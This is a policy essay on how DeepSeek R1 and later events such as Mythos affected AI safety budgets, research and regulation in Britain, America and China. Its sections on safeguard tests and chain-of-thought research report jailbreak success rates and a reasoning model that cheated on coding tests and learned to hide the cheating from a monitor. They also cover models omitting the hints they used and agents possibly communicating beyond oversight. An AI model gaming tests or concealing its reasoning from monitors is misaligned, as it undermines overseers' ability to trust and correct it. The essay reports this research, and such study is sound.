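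The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give if the company's value rises. The investment boom associated with the race can therefore increase safety funding through donors who own part of an AI company. Manifund expects the foundation to give about $250 million for AI safety in 2026, although by 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. However, because the foundation depends on OpenAI's success, it may be a less comfortable source of money for research that criticizes OpenAI.

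### Public budgets

The British and American institutes had very different budgets before R1, and still do.

| Institute | Before R1 | First budgets after R1 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £100m in initial funding for the 2023 task force | £66m for 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30 | An extra £120m, announced in October 2026 |
| America's CAISI | About $10m for 2024 | $10m for 2026 | $28m requested for 2027 |

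Britain's science and technology department planned the £60 million a year to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025), a cut of 9% from 2025/26 before inflation. The money came from a June 2025 settlement that funded the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which ministers had published a week before R1's release. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute's £240 million over four years was part of £2 billion for that plan. The rest included a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit to build up British AI. In the first British budget after R1, funding for safety testing stayed roughly level while spending on AI itself rose sharply.

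The increase came in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents one package to spread the benefits of AI, help British AI companies grow and protect the country from threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the institute's share as £120 million, with another £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory. It links the decision to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had increased pressure on governments. The extra money equals half of the institute's planned four-year budget. It seems to have resulted far more from dangerous failures by American models than from the strength of a Chinese model.

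The American figures vary slightly by source. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress put CAISI's allocation for the 2026 budget year at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, start from $11 million, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses $15 million. By any of these figures, the budget was close to its level before R1. The British institute's £66 million is worth nearly $90 million, about nine times the $10 million figure.

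The administration's request for $28 million is the best evidence that race framing can bring in money for safety testing. Gates and Szakal explain that the increase would speed up innovation and the spread of American AI, and support America's "dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI would use the money to test whether commercial models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and to analyse leading Chinese models. R1 made analysing Chinese models matter, so some of the extra $17 million is probably due to it. The members of Congress who asked for more money used the same reasoning and wrote about keeping America's "edge".

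Congress has not agreed to the request. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write CAISI into law and authorise funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Alongside the request, the administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by ending projects that members of Congress had added. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it, three times what the administration requested.

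The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, recommended a safety research programme, and this seems to have led to some funded research, though the sums are small. DARPA and the National Science Foundation now run AI Forge, which works with CAISI on much the same topics as the plan recommended. According to Manifund, AI Forge's second round offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

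*A genealogy of AI safety*, which collects 323 events in the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be true of 2023 itself, when Britain set up its £100 million task force, but it looks wrong for later years. The dataset includes only individually listed grants, not donors' totals, so it shows about $335 million in grants from 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone.

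### People, and the growth of AI as a whole

Nobody keeps an official count of people working on AI safety. The most careful attempt adds up staff at organisations known for this work, using their websites:

| | 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | About 300 | About 600 |
| Policy, governance and other work | About 100 | About 500 |
| **Total** | **About 400** | **About 1,100** |

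There is no comparable count for the years in between or for 2026. The method misses many academics, Chinese groups and people at AI companies who don't describe their work as safety, and it includes some staff at broad institutes who spend little time on it. The growth in policy work is partly due to a better search in the second count. For technical research, a curve fitted to the data rises by 21% a year, and the rise began well before 2025. A count made eight months after R1's release would show little of its effect, because changing careers and hiring take time.

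The number of new organisations isn't evidence of a rush into the field either. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 founded in 2024, the year before R1 and the highest total on record, and seven in 2025. The true fall is probably smaller, because young organisations are easy to miss.

People working on safety have become a smaller share of the field. The number of technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, while OpenAI grew by nearly 80% a year, from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which is about 41% a year.

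Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned a little under $320 billion of capital spending in early 2025 and roughly $650 billion a year later. Their plans about doubled, while safety grants from the eight funders with figures for both years grew 2.5 times. Safety grants have therefore probably risen relative to the companies' planned spending, but from a very low base. Even if every 2026 target in Manifund's list is met, all 13 funders together will give less than $3 for every $1,000 that the four companies planned to spend, mostly on data centres.

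This comparison leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could change the result considerably. None of the leading companies publishes a figure for this that can be compared from year to year. Some of their money also goes to outside researchers. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

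Philanthropists now seem to have more money than they can give away well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says that dozens of donors hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field over several years, but that very few advisers can find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Coefficient has started to create organisations to fund as well as choose existing ones. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards. The number of researchers will probably lag behind the grants for some time, because experienced people can't be added as quickly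 as money.

### What tests of R1's safeguards led to

On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco, a networking and security company, and the University of Pennsylvania published the results of a test of R1. They used an automated technique for getting past safeguards with 50 prompts picked at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and R1 refused none of the prompts.

| Model | Refused, out of 50 | Refusal rate |
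|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2 | 4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 7 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 18 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 32 | 64% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37 | 74% |

With 50 prompts, a score of zero is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. The test is therefore good evidence that R1 refused harmful prompts much less often than o1-preview, the American reasoning model in the comparison, but it is no evidence that R1 was worse than Llama, since a difference of two prompts could easily be chance. Most news reports gave R1's 100% failure rate and left out the 96% for Meta's Llama. The scores suggest that a developer's effort on safeguards matters more than its country. Cisco also had a commercial interest, having announced a product for protecting AI systems two weeks earlier.

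Dario Amodei raised a more serious danger a few days later on *ChinaTalk*, a podcast about Chinese technology. The interview covered the information R1 gave about biological weapons and how Washington should update its export controls (Schneider, 2025). Amodei said R1 had done worse than practically any other model in Anthropic's tests, which look for dangerous information that is hard to find in textbooks or online. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's current models were dangerous in this way, though later ones might be. Anthropic did not publish the number of questions or a refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

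DeepSeek published its own safety figures in September, with the *Nature* paper. Scientific American reports that the researchers added information about safety in response to the referees. In the supplement, they rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. They judged about 25% of R1's answers to 1,120 questions unsafe. When they added known tricks for getting past safeguards, the figure rose to 86%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. With DeepSeek's own filter switched on, it was 4%, but the filter runs on the company's servers and does not come with the downloaded model. The "moderate" rating is therefore fair for ordinary use but generous for R1 under attack, where DeepSeek's result is close to Cisco's.

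*Nature*'s referees got DeepSeek to publish details about R1 that no government had required it to disclose. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told *Scientific American* that without a norm of publishing such details, it becomes very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, written by someone who studies AI governance, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it consists of fixed tests, whereas real attackers adapt. It also objects that DeepSeek's paper doesn't discuss who is responsible when the model produces something harmful.

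People mostly used these results to argue against relying on Chinese models, for tighter export controls or, in Anthropic's case, for a government that could test models itself. None of the British, American or philanthropic funding documents described above cites Cisco's test, Amodei's remarks or the *Nature* supplement. The closest link to spending is CAISI, which later made similar comparisons and may now get money to analyse more Chinese models. That would modestly improve safety testing but would not make R1 itself any safer, since people had downloaded its weights millions of times by then.

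### Chains of thought as research material

R1 had a more useful effect on researchers who already had funding. A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token. To solve a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so at least some of its real reasoning passes through text. A person or a second model can check that text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat, before the model acts.

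Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in a paper of March 2025. They watched one of the company's reasoning models learn to pass coding tests, sometimes by cheating instead of solving the task. A weaker model caught about 60% of the main kinds of cheating when it saw only the reasoning model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues then penalised the reasoning model for writing about cheating. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, and the weaker model no longer noticed. The researchers advised developers not to train chains of thought to look good, even though this leaves some ugly text in them.

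OpenAI could do that experiment because it could read its own models' hidden chains of thought. R1's chains of thought were visible, so other people could do similar work. A month later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chains of thought of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mention what influences their answers. They gave each model the same questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint. R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of such cases and Claude in 25%. So a monitor can learn a lot from a chain of thought that mentions something bad, but much less from one that doesn't.

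These two results are more compatible than they seem. A model can use a hint without writing about it because using the hint takes almost no work, but cheating on a complicated coding task usually takes several steps that the model needs to write down. Monitoring should therefore work best on the long, difficult tasks where a model could do the most harm, unless training has taught the model to hide its intentions.

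In July 2025 Korbak and about 40 co-authors made the case for this approach in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities and non-profits, so the race had not stopped people at rival companies from agreeing on a safety problem. They called readable reasoning an opportunity that could easily disappear, because heavier reinforcement learning might push models towards a shorthand that people can't follow, and new designs might let them reason in numbers that nobody can read. They made non-binding requests that developers measure how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning, publish the results and take them into account when deciding how to train and release a model.

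The open weights helped a different kind of research, because they let scientists record what happens inside a model at each step, change it and see how the answer changes. None of this is possible through a chat window. In April 2025 the start-up Goodfire published tools for interpreting the full R1, made by training a second network to split the model's internal activity into simpler parts. University groups without computers large enough for the full model could use the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, some of which run on a single graphics card. These models were free, and the groups did not need a company's permission to publish what they found.

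Interest in interpretability was growing steeply well before R1. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates this interest by counting papers that match certain terms, and finds a rise from about 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Alibaba released a preview of an open reasoning model before R1, Anthropic began to show Claude's chain of thought in February 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Without R1, outside researchers would probably have got a good open reasoning model some months later. But researchers were deciding what to study during those months, and R1 was the strongest model whose internals they could examine. The case that R1 influenced safety research is stronger than the case that it influenced safety budgets.

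The same openness that helped researchers also helped people who wanted to remove R1's safeguards. No published figure allows a comparison of the two uses, and whether the research is worth the added risk probably depends on how dangerous the model is. It probably was for R1, which Amodei himself did not consider dangerous. For a much stronger open model, the risk could easily outweigh the value of the research.

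By 2026 developers and outside testers commonly read chains of thought when they checked reasoning models. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not clearly made monitoring harder. These results were better than many had expected, but nobody can yet guarantee that a chain of thought is complete or truthful. The problem has grown as companies have put large teams of agents to work together. If agents come to rely on messages that people can't follow, reading each agent's chain of thought will reveal only part of what they do. In September 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, released software for studying the languages that AI agents develop among themselves, aiming to keep their communication open to monitoring.

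## How China responded to its own success

R1 gave Chinese officials more confidence and a good story about beating American restrictions. In that story, depending on foreign technology was a greater danger than coming second, so the story only partly fits the definition of race framing. The government kept to its existing plan of spreading AI through the economy. Safety measures also increased after R1, but nearly all of those that address the most serious risks are voluntary.

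### The official welcome

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street did. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Liang Wenfeng had his company release R1 around noon on 20 January 2025 and then left for the leadership compound in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions there on the government's annual work report. Liang was the only guest from a language model company, and the others included bankers and a champion gymnast. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), a state media profile of Liang, includes a picture of him speaking. Officials had presumably invited him before R1 came out, so they more likely did so because of V3 than R1.

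On 17 February Liang attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and dozens of entrepreneurs, but he was not one of the six who spoke, according to Fortune (2025) and the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The speakers came mostly from companies that make physical products, such as Huawei and the robot maker Unitree. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's aims, the sceptic treats the meeting as a signal that the crackdown on technology companies was over. The meeting seems more likely to have been that signal than a promise to fund DeepSeek's research, since nobody announced any such funding.

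State media and bloggers presented R1 as a defeat for American export controls, as they had a Huawei phone in 2023, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025). Defense One (2025) reports that Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist *Global Times*, also took R1 as proof that the sanctions had failed. The *Global Times* made a similar argument on 28 January but called for cooperation instead of competition, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*.

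The foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the best-known version on 7 March. He placed DeepSeek in a line of achievements that began with China's atomic bombs and satellites, and said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, 2025). In the same answer he objected to a technological "iron curtain" and offered to share China's innovations with other countries.

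Unlike American politicians, who described a lead they might lose, Wang described pressure that China had already overcome. Both accounts support more spending on AI, but Wang's gives less reason to race. Wang also left out DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia, which Liu and Widder found Chinese engineers discussing openly online.

### The Politburo session and the AI+ initiative

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an expert usually gives a lecture and Xi then gives his own view. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and software, and wanted AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

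R1 may have prompted the session. ChinaTalk points out that one lecturer needed more than three months to prepare for an earlier session, so planning that began in January would have ended in late April. But no official gave R1 as the reason. The session also came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and the 2018 session came about as long after the AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Party may simply take that long to respond to a major advance.

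How competitive Xi sounded depends partly on the translation. Georgetown University's translation of the summary has him wanting to "seize this critical moment and win superiority". The most competitive version is a subheading in the state newspaper *China Daily* about gaining "first-mover advantage", which seems to come from the same phrase (Cao, 2025, *Xi urges sound AI advancement*). Xi had also talked this way long before R1. In 2018 he called AI a lever to "seize the initiative in global scientific and technological competition" (quoted in Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*).

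Xi's language on safety changed more. In the same speech, three months after R1, he asked for faster progress but also called AI's risks "unprecedented" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk considers this more specific than earlier policy statements, and possibly stronger than anything Xi had said before.

In August, the State Council (2025) issued the main policy document, which set out an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, everyday welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for adoption of the new generation of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without having the world's most capable model.

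R1 did not produce AI+, which was already in the government's 2024 work report. It may have influenced the section on open-source AI, in which the State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that DeepSeek raised China's confidence and convinced policymakers "to push hard on tech advancement now". The documents are more consistent with that description than with a change of goal.

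### Is China racing to AGI?

Some Chinese companies want AGI. Liang has said, "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive named AGI as the company's ultimate goal after promising about $52 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Liang repeated his aim to investors in 2026, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

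The government's aims are harder to establish, partly because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks without necessarily matching people at all of them. The Politburo used the term in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites a later article in the Party's newspaper that explained it in the more modest sense. When the industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI", the projects included data centres with 1,024 chips, about half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

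Johnson makes the strongest case that the government is pursuing AGI. He traces the aim from the 2017 national plan through an institute for general AI that Beijing's city government backed in 2020, the city's 2023 measures on "exploring new paths toward AGI", and a Shanghai programme of April 2025. In his view, adopting AI widely and advancing the frontier reinforce each other, because adoption brings in money and political support for research. If he is right, a focus on applications would not be evidence against an interest in AGI.

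That last point weakens any argument that rests on AI+ alone. But Johnson also treats the State Council's targets for agents and large models as "applied AGI". If every plan to use a capable model counts as pursuing AGI, almost any large country is pursuing it. Transformer notes that the AI+ document does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring "development paths" for general AI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Congress a month later that reaching AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal (Chan, 2026).

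Spending and computing power help test the statements. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money was for robotics, drones, biotechnology and new materials as well as models and chips. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of Amazon's capital spending in 2024. According to ChinaTalk, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but they went into many smaller centres that were often partly idle. Transformer found no concerted government effort to pool computing power by spring 2026.

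These figures have two weaknesses as evidence of intent. Export controls kept the best chips scarce, so Chinese companies might have built larger clusters if they could have obtained more chips. Computing power also matters less if there is another route to AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, describes a project in Wuhan to develop AI agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, an approach that Beijing scientists proposed in 2021 as a route to AGI. The scattering of chips is therefore strong evidence against an American-style race but only weak evidence against an interest in AGI.

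The argument from modest investment is also weaker now. In early 2025, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June 2026. State money has also become much more important to the sector, and *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a debate about how it affects risk-taking. Still, Liang kept control of DeepSeek by leading the round himself, and $7.4 billion is only about 1% of what the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026.

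Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government supports them as part of a broader industrial policy. There is little evidence that Chinese leaders expect AGI within a few years or believe that whoever gets it first will dominate for good, as Biden's officials came to believe. In 2023, regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to offer its chatbot to the public, which would be odd for a government that thought it was in such a race. That could change, and ChinaTalk suggested watching for a radical concentration of resources along with a change in how leaders talk. So far, state funding has grown without either.

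### Chinese safety measures

China already had binding rules on AI before R1, but they dealt mostly with content and public-facing services. Measures that address dangerous abilities or loss of control are much less demanding.

| Date | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Rules on generative AI services | Binding: security assessments and registration for many public services, and controls on content |
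| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments from an industry alliance, with 17 companies signing | Voluntary: companies promise to test models for risks, set up safety teams and be more open about their models |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Nothing: a network of research bodies with no power over companies |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nothing directly: guidance that later standards can draw on |
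| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Commits the state to better risk monitoring and supervision, without specific tests for advanced models |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Policy guidance, with more on loss of control |
| Late 2026 | Plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle | Nothing yet |

The companies made their commitments a month before R1, so R1 cannot have prompted them. The February network, China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, debuted at the Paris summit, where its documents mentioned early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk judged in spring 2025 that it was mostly a talking shop for dealing with foreigners. The Cairo Review essay, whose author attended the closed meeting where China presented the network, is more favorable and credits the network's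 members with advanced work on testing models. Both assessments may be right, since member institutes can do good research even if the network has no authority.

DeepSeek signed the December commitments, then released R1 without a safety evaluation and published one only eight months later. Nobody penalised the company for the delay, which shows how little the commitments bound it. DeepSeek did more in 2026, when it commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

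Other companies went further that autumn. Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including outside tests for the most serious risks, which Thorbecke says was a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Zhipu reviewed the security of its new model before releasing the weights in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download.

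These steps started from a low level. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only about 31 of them (3.6%) came with a safety report. The improvement at five companies is encouraging, but a few weeks is too short to show that it will last when a rival is about to release a better model.

R1 made open weights a source of national pride, but they could become harder to defend. Xi again promoted open-source AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, along with a new World AI Cooperation Organization whose 29 founding signatories included no major Western democracy. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced Chinese models. Company leaders at the conference said they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

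### How the two race stories affect each other

Chinese successes have clearly given Americans new arguments for racing, and politicians and companies cited R1 when making them. The evidence that these successes affected policy is weaker, because most of the people and companies citing R1 already wanted the same policies.

There is far less evidence that American talk of a race weakened supporters of safety in China, and it comes mainly from one remark. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The participant is unnamed, and both Samm Sacks and Transformer are critics of the race narrative.

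The remark is still believable. It is harder for an official to propose slowing down for safety when the other side has just announced that it is racing for global dominance. American advocates of cooperation have the same problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

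The American plan may have weakened China's safety advocates, but it did not stop them. Regulators published the second governance framework less than two months later and included preventing loss of control among its principles. More measures followed in 2026. The advocates might have achieved more without the plan, perhaps including binding rules, but no published evidence shows what they had to give up.

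American restrictions may have had more effect than American rhetoric. According to the Cairo Review essay, Washington blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to take part in international conferences. That directly reduces contact between safety researchers. The restrictions also supported Wang Yi's account of blockade and breakthrough, although China would have tried to make its own advanced chips anyway.

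Thorbecke attributes the Chinese companies' new caution partly to the debate abroad about AI's most extreme dangers and partly to growing pressure at home. She adds that the Communist Party has its own reason to care about safety, because it values control and has little to gain from AI systems that nobody controls.

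## What decides whether a shock brings safety measures or faster racing

R1 pushed American policy under President Trump towards competition. Little more than a year later, he set up a scheme for testing advanced models before release because an American model had proved unusually good at hacking, although he had promised to keep government out of the industry's way. A comparison of R1 with four other shocks suggests that the kind of surprise determines which problem officials take up, and that their existing aims and the proposals already available then determine how they respond.

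### Two tools from political science

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The politics stream includes who is in power, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public will accept. Policy is most likely to change when someone connects a problem to a ready proposal while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called such a moment a window, and windows usually close quickly.

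A focusing event can open a policy window. The political scientist Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose idea in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. By his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event seldom opens a window. Officials more often act after several events have shown them the same problem.

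R1 meets only part of the definition. The market fall was sudden, and senators heard about it when everyone else did, but the harm was a loss for investors and a feared loss of national power. R1 better fits Kingdon's description of symbols that catch on because they sum up something people already half believe. Many people in Washington already thought China was catching up, and "DeepSeek" became a short way of saying so. Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that large events also become symbols, and that people then give them whatever meaning suits their goals.

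His American examples are a warning against giving an event too much credit:

- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider powers. Many of its provisions had been on conservatives' wish lists for years, and the commission that studied the attacks reported only in 2004.
- Many people think the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 ended the growth of nuclear power. Research that Birkland cites found that the civilian nuclear option was practically dead by 1974. The industry even presented the accident as a success for its safety systems.
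- School shootings get enormous attention and prompt many explanations, from guns to video games. Congress mostly responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few things it could easily legislate on.

Birkland concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create new politics by itself. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed an oil pollution law the next year. R1 mostly sped up policies that officials already favoured.

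### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. People were surprised by what a computer could now do with ordinary language. American companies were so clearly ahead that few people asked who was leading.

Companies were the first to react to ChatGPT, and they raced each other. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest billions more in OpenAI, and Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots on consecutive days that February.

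The safety response came mostly after GPT-4. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then Sam Altman had asked senators to require licences for the most powerful models.

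Governments moved fast by their own standards. Britain announced its AI task force in April 2023, and in July seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In November, seven and a half months after GPT-4's release, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration on AI's risks at the Bletchley summit, and the first two safety institutes were announced.

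Most of these measures were voluntary, and the next president could easily undo the binding part, Biden's order. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, reviewed almost two years of work by groups worried about advanced AI and judged that the opportunity had been too small for their ambitions. A lack of preparation was probably one reason. Schiff studied 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found very little attention to events or statistics that raised social and ethical concerns. Officials could set up a safety institute without a new law, but they had no licensing scheme ready to put before Congress.

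The shock of ChatGPT also helped the largest technology firms. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) apply Kingdon's multiple streams framework to generative AI and treat ChatGPT as a focusing event that further concentrated power in those firms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the firms, recalls that they spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and doubts that they meant it.

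### Mythos and American testing policy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some had gone unnoticed for decades, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave a small group of companies access through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

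The danger was easy for officials to grasp, because banks run on that software. Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve head Jerome Powell called in finance leaders about it, GZERO Media reports. Trump's staff met Amodei a week later. Officials also wanted to use the model themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the administration was trying to stop more private users from getting Mythos while it drafted a way for federal agencies to adopt it, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

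By May the administration had a draft order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of it dealt with the government's own computers, but it also invited developers to have their strongest models tested and to give the government up to 90 days' access before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this about as modest an intervention as the government could put on paper. It built on agreements that CAISI, the former safety institute, had already signed with leading developers.

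Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May in front of company leaders, but his staff cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had just spoken with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies down and let China take the lead.

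Race framing may not have been the main reason Trump postponed the safety measure, though it looks that way. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". If so, he might have postponed the order even without a Chinese rival, and the race was only the most presentable reason. Concern about the race also did not hold him back for long.

On 2 June, twelve days later, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the consultations. Nobody has fully explained why Trump changed his mind.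 Bessent's camp wanted the order. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had asked for mandatory tests, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI.

The testing scheme works as follows, according to the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
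2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump also ruled out any mandatory licence under this part of the order. Eight days later, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The order's tests are voluntary and cover only cyberattacks. Still, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system would first need a government test for detecting when a model has become dangerous.

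Sacks's worry about lost time was partly justified. If the American lead was about four months in early 2026, 90 days would be three-quarters of it and 30 days a quarter. But the actual loss would be smaller, because a company can let officials test a model while it does its own testing and trains the next one.

Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic under export control law to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching both off for every customer. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws found with it were minor and could also be found with other public models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account. It did agree that the government should be able to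 block unsafe releases, but under a clear process set out in law. The models came back on 1 July.

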